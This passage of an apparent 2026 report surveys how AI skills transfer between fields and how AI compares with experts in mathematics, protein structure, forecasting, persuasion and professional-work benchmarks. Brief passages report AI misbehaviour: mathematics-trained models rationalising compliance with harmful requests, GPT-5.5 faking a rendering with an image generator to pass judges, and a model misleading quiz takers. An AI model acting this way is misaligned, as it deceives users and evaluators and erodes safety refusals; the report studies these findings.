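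*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses gradients to choose which field a model should practise next. It found that transfer varies sharply with the field of training, and that training in the field where a model is learning fastest may do little for the others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared four fields and found that training on one improved another in nine of the twelve possible pairings. Its figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with ordinary scores. Training on mathematics raised the minimum for general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points.

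Transfer can thus be strong in one direction and absent in the other. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this. The results fit neither of Burnham's worlds exactly. Training on mathematics seems to give models something fairly general, but database queries and logic puzzles need a lot of separate work.

### From checkable to open-ended tasks

All of this transfer was to tests with clear answers, which work such as legal advice rarely has.

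*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) examined transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks by varying the training tasks and the grader separately. One grader checked final answers, and the other was a reward model, an AI model that estimates how good people would find a response. Training on ordinary chat requests with the reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with the checker. But improvement on open-ended tasks soon levelled off with the checker, whatever the training tasks were. It was larger with the reward model, and grew as the training tasks became more open-ended.

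This is evidence that getting better at mathematics does not automatically make a model better at giving advice. It also suggests that the lack of a reliable way to check answers is less of an obstacle than it seems, because even an AI model's judgement can serve as a training signal. But AI models also judged the open-ended answers, and they may favour the same features as the reward model even if those features don't make the answers more useful to people. The models in the study were also small and answered without long reasoning, so stronger models might transfer more of what they learn between tasks.

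Results are similar for tasks that take many steps. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models to act in one simulated environment and tested them in others. Most improved in the new environments, but less than in the one they had trained in, and some got worse. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that models transferred better when their training environments had more information to take in and required more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant information to an environment also helped, perhaps because the model had to learn what to ignore.

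Harmful habits can also transfer. After mathematics training with full reasoning, Ren and colleagues' models complied with more harmful requests. They often justified complying, for instance by describing an answer as "for educational purposes". Such self-justification appeared in 67% of the model's responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training on final solutions only and 6% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles and treated its own refusal as one of them.

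### Weaker evidence from commercial models

These experiments mostly used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and, at most, a few hundred thousand training examples. Ren and colleagues found more transfer in stronger models, so the best commercial models may show more transfer than the models tested here. But the companies don't publish everything they train on, so outsiders have only indirect evidence.

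Burnham points out that developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including environments for particular industries. Such an environment might imitate an accounting system, with tasks and a way to score them. Developers would have little reason to buy it if practice in mathematics were enough to make a model a good accountant.

Burnham accepts that developers might buy specialised environments even if transfer is excellent. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training raised a model's programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%, but programming training raised it to 66.9%, so a company that competes on programming would pay for the extra 12 points. The environments might also teach skills that help in many industries, in which case buying them would be a way to benefit from transfer. It would be more useful to know how much models improve in industries for which the developer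 bought no environments, but outsiders rarely know which industries those are.

Anthropic links Claude Fable 5.2's result on RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, to skills that it never explicitly trained the model for. This would be a striking case of transfer if the model had learned to handle robots from programming and reasoning about images, which seem far removed from robotics. But even without explicit training in robotics, the model could have learned about robots from the many textbooks, manuals and control programs on the web. It would then be using knowledge of robotics rather than transferring skills from other fields.

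The company also chooses which surprising successes to announce. Out of hundreds of benchmarks, a few are likely to show unexpectedly good results even if transfer is usually weak. Anthropic could test its explanation by training two smaller models, one with the robotics material and one without, and comparing their scores.

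## Mathematics, protein structure and forecasting: fields where answers can be checked

Chess and Go have both a numerical score and a reliable check. Other fields often lack one of these or get it only after a delay. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but mathematicians have no scale for how much a theorem is worth. Forecasters get an exact score for their predictions, but only after the events. Comparing such fields gives some idea of whether AI needs the score, the check or both to surpass human experts.

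### The argument that most tasks aren't like chess

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a single spectrum of intelligence and think that human performance has different limits in different fields. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan names three. In chess, the limit is computation, because people can't examine enough positions, so a faster machine has a lot of room to do better. In writing, the limit is the task itself, since there may be no essay as far above the best human essays as Stockfish's play is above Kasparov's. In medical research, the limit is knowledge that only experiments can supply, and a cleverer researcher would still have to wait for the results. Only the first limit lets AI pull far ahead by computing more, and Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

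He and Kapoor made two predictions that others can test. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams with simple software. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that forecasting doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of calculation as chess does. They think good forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the part of the future that nobody could predict from the available information.

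Scott Alexander objected that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasts, so it would be odd if people had reached the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they mean people with training, data and tools, and that better polling or AI-assisted research can lower the irreducible error for everyone. Their reply answers the point about evolution but doesn't establish how far today's best teams are from the limit.

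### Mathematics: a reliable check but no score

In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By December 2026, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI had helped to resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

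To make the list, djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. This is better than picking important problems by hand, which may favour those that AI has just solved. But mentions measure attention, so a famous problem that little else depends on can rank above an obscure one that is blocking progress in a whole field.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can do by searching through millions of cases until one disproves a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

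On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers by an unreleased model. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company gave the model 4,000 problems and that it solved 372, or about 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, very roughly $100 to $1,000 worth.

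The 9% means little by itself because it depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were. OpenAI also didn't release a list of the failures, which would have shown whether the model fails at particular kinds of mathematics or just at the hardest problems of every kind.

#### The Riemann hypothesis, from problem to proof

Bernhard Riemann posed the most famous of these problems in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

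ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum has a finite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, a simple formula for the number of primes below x is never wrong by more than about (√x × ln x) / (8π), once x is above a few thousand. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's error there would be at most about 1.1 million.

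Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros. There are infinitely many zeros, though, so no number of examples could prove it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

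Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the basic rules of logic or something already proved. Many earlier results are in Mathlib, a large shared library. A fairly small core program does the final checking, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. The day after the Claude-Alpöge Riemann proof was announced, independent mathematicians reported that several different checking programs had accepted every step, a check that took hours. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, quotes a joint statement from the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Others then shortened it to 300,000 lines and later to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

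People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. For the Riemann hypothesis this is fairly easy, because the statement takes only a few lines and specialists know exactly what it should be. The check can fail when AI agents work through thousands of obscure problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website, Left to Solve, where volunteers have their AI agents work on open problems. Some agents produced valid proofs of statements that someone had translated into Lean incorrectly.

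The speed surprised even specialists. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Forecasters with excellent track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven by the end of 2026.

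A reliable check can't explain the timing, because mathematicians have had programs that check proofs since the 1970s. As with chess, the check existed long before machines could make good use of it. Not every discovery needed a complete formal check either. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times counted 127, or 34%. People had to read the model's written arguments for the rest.

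#### What a solved problem is worth

Lean can verify within hours that a proof is correct, but it can't show that anyone has learned much from it. Tao explained in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure a solution would require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. The proof may contain such ideas, but Understanding AI reports that it is still too long and rough for anyone to judge.

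More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had raised this problem in September, after OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem. Their open letter was titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also argue that companies that use famous problems as benchmarks may close off lines of research before that research produces new techniques and questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

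The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit makes a similar argument about incentives in *Slopocalypse* (2026). He writes that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems even though what matters is new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this by grabbing as much of the credit as it could. People who solved a problem after years of work usually came to understand something new. If a model solves hundreds in a few weeks, people may not gain that understanding.

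This is a good objection to using the number of solved problems to measure mathematical progress, but a much weaker one to using it to measure what AI can do. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would have done something no person has managed in 167 years, even if the proof were dull.

There is also no agreed way to weight the solved problems by importance. Left to Solve reported 2,616 within days of its launch, about seven times as many as OpenAI's release, but many were minor questions about sequences of whole numbers, so nobody would say that the volunteers had achieved seven times as much. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI is clearly adding to mathematical work, with the number of new papers doubling in some areas in under a year, but calls the rate of solving problems from well-known lists a "crude metric" of its value.

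Two projects have tried to do better:

- ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs and say which is more important, then combines the answers into a ranking, much as Elo ratings combine games. Judgements by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models get a weight of 1.00 and those by DeepSeek's get 0.90, and the project describes these weights as modelling choices. On this list, OpenAI claimed results on 90 of the top 500.
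- Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems that it sorts into tiers of significance by asking mathematicians.

Both replace a missing score with opinions, from models in one case and from people in the other. But AI became very good at proving theorems without either. A proof-writing model requires a way to check whether its proofs are correct, which is possible even if nobody agrees on which theorems deserve a prize.

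### Protein structure: a score and a blind contest

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape in the laboratory can take months or years. For decades, researchers tried to predict the shape by computer.

Researchers measured their progress in predicting protein structures in a contest called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers or adjust a method to fit them. Teams receive only the order of the amino acids and submit their predictions.

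The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one as closely as they can. They then find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, and average the four figures. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considers a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results.

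From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins never got much above 40. DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered in 2018 and scored about 59. In 2020 a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all the proteins tested. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

AlphaFold competed against teams of experts with their own programs. It outperformed them in its first contest and came close to the accuracy of laboratory work in its second.

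Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold couldn't generate unlimited correct answers by playing against itself, because checking a prediction for a new protein requires an experiment. Instead, it relied mostly on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already published over half a century. A computer could check predictions against these structures almost instantly. DeepMind also had the system predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and trained it further on the predictions it was most confident about.

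Defector argues that experimental fields will be harder for AI to take over than deductive ones like mathematics. AlphaFold is a partial exception because it needed experiments that people had already done. A biologist who wanted a similar system for a question that laboratories have rarely studied would have to collect the data first.

AlphaFold also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor's three limits are hard to apply in advance. Before 2018, protein structure looked like a case of missing knowledge, because researchers usually found a protein's shape by experiment. In fact, the known structures contained enough information to predict most of the others, but people lacked a way to use it. Some problems in medical research may be similar, and we may not be able to tell which until someone solves one.

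A high GDT score doesn't mean a prediction is useful for every purpose. A prediction can put 95% of a protein in the right place and still be wrong about the small pocket where a drug would attach, which may be the only part a chemist cares about.

### Forecasting: an exact score with slow answers

The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives a candidate an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the candidate wins and 0.64 if the candidate loses. Saying 50% every time always gives 0.25.

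Forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A forecast of 90% sounds more impressive but has a worse expected score of 0.25. Without more information, no forecaster can average less than 0.21 on such questions, however clever they are. This is the irreducible error in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and chess programs face no such limit as they get better at beating people.

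#### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. It uses only questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. A program generates some of the questions, called "dataset questions", from public data. An example is whether a share price will rise. The others, called "market questions", come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and often concern one-off events.

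In 2024 the superforecasters were clearly ahead of every model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. That is roughly the difference between always giving a 68% probability to what actually happened and always giving 72%. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

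AI systems caught up with the superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several language models. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On market questions, the superforecasters still led in April, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above them on market questions too.

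Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to dispute this, but its main objection is sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate statistically how they would compare on the questions that models answer now, and it accepts that these estimates become less reliable with time.

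Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants can see the market's probability and do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entrants with that strategy. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because about 25 of 500 equally good forecasters would pass the usual 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The two may therefore be level partly because neither adds much to the market, as we would expect if prices are already close to the irreducible error.

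#### Live contests with people

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having paid professionals answer the same questions as AI systems, or bots, in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of bots did against the professionals. A score of 0 means that they did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
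|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

For the first year the bots made no visible progress, although language models were improving quickly in other fields. Then they closed nearly the whole gap with the professionals within a year. The last two results are too close to zero to show which group is better. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

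Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in another Metaculus contest, which ended in September. Winning against so many entrants takes luck as well as skill, so the result is compatible with a rough tie between the best people and the best systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. This evidence fits their prediction so far, since AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. But it is also consistent with AI being on its way to overtaking them, because any system that does so has to match them first.

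Progress in forecasting looks slow only next to mathematics, where AI went from a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. In forecasting, models went from clearly behind to about level in two years, far faster than chess programs crossed a similar range.

Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a government passed a new law compared with leaving the law alone. The government will observe only one of the two outcomes, so the Brier score can't be used to check the comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that experts think they are still behind superforecasters.

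### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments also give a number, such as how many people change their answer, but every measurement takes up a person's time. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested something close to Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction. People earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either a person, who could earn a bonus for success, or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with the model and 35% with a person.

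These quiz takers lost money by believing the model, so in one sense it persuaded them to act against their own interests, but it did this by misleading them about facts. It is harder to persuade people to do something they know will hurt them, especially when a lot is at stake. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, while the prediction is about trained people.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues, also in 2025, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Again, the human debaters had no special training. The experiments show that models can out-argue typical people in short online conversations, which counts somewhat against the prediction. A fair test would use experienced salespeople or negotiators and larger stakes.

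### How the fields compare

| Field | Numerical score | Cheap, reliable check | Practice data | Progress against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Unlimited, through self-play | Decades from beginner to champion |
| Mathematical proof | None for the worth of a result | Yes, for formal proofs | Many known problems, plus the model's own attempts | From school contest to Riemann hypothesis in 16 months |
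| Protein structure | Yes | Only for known structures | About 170,000 structures | Best in its first contest, near laboratory accuracy two years later |
| Forecasting | Yes | Only after the event | Past events, if the model hasn't already seen the outcome | From clearly behind to about level in two years |
| Persuasion | Yes, but rough | No, needs people | Conversations with participants | Ahead of untrained people by 2025, unclear for trained ones |

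AI passed mathematicians before it passed forecasters, the opposite of what we would expect if having a numerical score mattered most. In mathematics and protein structure, developers could test an enormous number of attempts against reliable answers, which fits Wei's verifier's law. But this comparison covers only five fields, and they differ in many other ways. AI companies spent millions of dollars on famous mathematical problems, while much of the work on forecasting came from small startups. Progress in chess was slow at a time when computers were far weaker.

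Forecasting is the most useful case to watch, because slow feedback and Narayanan and Kapoor's irreducible error could each explain why AI hasn't pulled ahead of professional forecasters. Startups get around the slow feedback by giving a bot only the information that was available before a past event, seeing what it would have predicted, changing its instructions and trying again. People can't practise like this because they can't forget what happened. If a lack of practice was the main obstacle, bots should soon be well ahead of the professionals, but if both are already near the limit set by irreducible error, they will stay about level however much the bots practise.

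## Tests on professional work

No program can reliably tell whether a price quote is clear or an engagement ring looks right, so tests on professional work depend on people's judgement. In some, experts compare an AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In others, judges decide whether a client would accept the work, or a marker checks it against a written list of requirements. AI systems have improved quickly on all of these tests, but a high score may not show everything an employer would want to know.

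### Blind comparison by experts

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a GDPval task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a possible client. The model receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces the quote as another spreadsheet. Other experts in the occupation then compare the model's quote with a professional's, both unlabelled, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes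 more than an hour. In the first round of results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt. A model with four wins, one tie and four losses on a task would have a win-or-tie rate of 56% on that task.

The labels were hidden, but the style sometimes gave the model away. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% wins or ties on the 220 public tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra, but we can't compare that gain with the earlier figures.

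The public tasks may now overstate what models can do. Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, scored five models on the public tasks and on an extended set that it had held back. Fable 5 fell from 78.6% to 65.3%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 85.2% to 57.8%. Fable 5 went from last of the five to first. Some developers had probably trained their models on tasks more like the public ones. The new tasks may also be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash lost about twice as many points as Fable 5.

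A win rate also says little about how much time a model saves. The public tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. An expert who tries GPT-5 once, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough, should expect to need

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

where 4.5 minutes is GPT-5's own working time. GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as the expert, but the whole job takes only 11% less time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, it takes 464 minutes, longer than doing the work without AI. At a win rate of 60% it would take about 275.

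This calculation treats every loss as equally bad. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate how serious GPT-5's losses were, and they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, a rating for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, any one of which could do more harm than all the time saved is worth.

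### Acceptance by a client or maintainer

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that professionals have already completed, mostly for clients on a freelance platform. The projects include animations, floor plans and product designs, and took an average of 29 hours. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked three judges to compare each AI system's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy the items on a list and still look unprofessional.

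In one project, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular emerald-cut stone and wants to see it with a marquise-cut stone, an oval with pointed ends. The designer must deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows several attempts. Fable 5's ring looks much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded. A client wouldn't accept it as finished work, so it scores zero, the same as a corrupted file.

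Because near misses count for nothing, the score can stay low for a long time while the work improves, and then rise quickly:

| Date | Best system | Accepted projects | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

Some of this rise comes from better testing. The first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the team extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably account for most of the later gains.

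#### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In software, developers long relied on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and changes the code, and a program runs tests based on the original programmers' solution. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, because models had been trained on some of the problems and many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

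The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test calls a new function by the name the original programmer gave it, but the problem description doesn't mention that name. A good programmer who chooses another name will fail, while a model that has memorised the original solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorisation rather than better programming.

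A project's maintainer may reject correct code if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes by whether a maintainer would accept them. In June 2026, The Decoder reported that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, compared with 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of real software problems. The tasks differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the maintainers' higher standards.

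Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 49.1% for that model and 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

### A written list of requirements

Checking work against a list is cheaper than paying experts to compare whole documents, and an AI model can often do it. Brand and Burnham describe a legal task from Mercor's APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting. A company has had a data breach, and the model being tested must decide whether the exposed data counts as personal data under the European Union's privacy law. It can search files that include the details of the breach, but also documents about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the EU. An AI model then checks the answer against a list of facts.

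If a task has ten requirements, such as identifying the exposed data and applying the right definition, an answer that meets nine of them scores 90% when the benchmark gives partial credit and zero when it requires all ten. Partial credit is the more useful measure for a lawyer who will edit the answer anyway, but the missing item may make the answer worthless to one who wants to send it straight to a client. Harvey LAB-AA, another legal benchmark, uses the all-or-nothing rule for its main score, so a submission with an invented citation scores zero.

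A small improvement in reliability can cause a sudden rise in the number of acceptable projects. If an assignment has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 95% but it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. If it improves to 99%, its average score rises by only four points, but the share of perfect assignments rises to 82%.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, reports both the share of tasks passed and the average score. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives early results from June 2026. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks and averaged 42.8% when running in OpenAI's Codex. In a different program, it passed slightly fewer tasks (23.0%) but had a higher average score (45.8%). On the hardest of three levels, most systems passed no tasks.

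In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's average was 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2's and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra's average covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. This difference in tasks probably doesn't explain the whole lead over Fable. If GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 50%, for example, perfect scores on the nine extra tasks would account for only 4 of the 5.5 points.

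A list of requirements can also miss what people notice when they look at the work as a whole. On AA-Briefcase, the benchmark of simulated business projects, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 meet nearly the same share of the listed requirements, 61.8% and 61.2%. But Opus has an Elo rating of 1,800 and Gemini has one of 1,611, which means that Opus's work should win about three-quarters of direct comparisons between them.

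### What judges can and can't see

A win rate compares a model with one professional's work on each task, which is a limited standard. A model whose work is better than that of 90% of experts will beat a randomly chosen expert 90% of the time, but the best of ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A model better than every living expert will win every comparison, and so will one that is far better still. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with work from increasingly strong models, which would keep the comparison informative, just as chess programs can still earn higher ratings by playing one another.

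Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. If the professional's quote for medical equipment is complete, correct and easy to read, a better model may only be able to tie with it. Brand and Burnham point out that nobody knows what win rate a perfect system could reach on GDPval.

Disagreement between judges further lowers the ceiling on a model's measured win rate. In GDPval, two experts agree about 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that judges make independent mistakes equally often, each must pick the better work about 82% of the time, because 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A model whose work was better on every task would then have a measured win rate of about 82%. When new experts rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings put its work ahead of the professional's.

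Adding judges reduces random errors but not errors that all of them share. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first thought the program's 37th move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and they later considered the move brilliant. Experts scoring each move as it was played would have marked AlphaGo down for one of its best. A client may wait years to find out whether a contract was well drafted, and until then, a strange clause that later prevents a lawsuit may look like an error.

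High agreement between judges can also be misleading. Mazeika and colleagues report that RLI judges agreed 94.4% of the time about whether to accept a project. But nearly every early project failed, and two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers did check every AI project marked as successful, which protects against undeserved passes. The judges spent an average of 11 minutes on work that had taken people 29 hours. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to need more time and experience as AI systems' work becomes more complex.

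AI systems can do better work than human judges are able to recognise. If a model drafts better contracts than any lawyer, its clients will have fewer disputes whether or not a panel of lawyers prefers its drafts. If scores level off, researchers could test whether the judges are the cause, for instance by planting serious errors in some documents or using old cases whose outcomes are known.

However, a limit on measurement can become a limit on capability if developers train models to please the same judges. Training then won't reward improvements or penalise flaws that the judges can't see. The Center for AI Safety gives an example of how this could go wrong, from an RLI project in which a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a malformed model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering the model.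 A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file.

The center built an AI judge to save money and adjusted it to accept about as many projects from older models as people did. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. It still ranked the models in almost the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but training a model with it would risk teaching the model to fake pictures.

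### Does a capability index predict work?

Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the RLI, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%, but leads by only 174 to 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ratio of the two ECI values isn't meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A better test is whether a single S-shaped curve can connect ECI values to RLI scores.

We can check this with the ECI's own formula, σ(α(C − D)). A curve through the results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 has a slope α of 0.146 and a difficulty D of 176.4. The ECI values for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 come from Mantell and Stewart:

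| Model | ECI | Score predicted by the curve | Actual RLI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 17.9% (used to draw the curve) | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 25% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 25% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% (used to draw the curve) | 41.3% |

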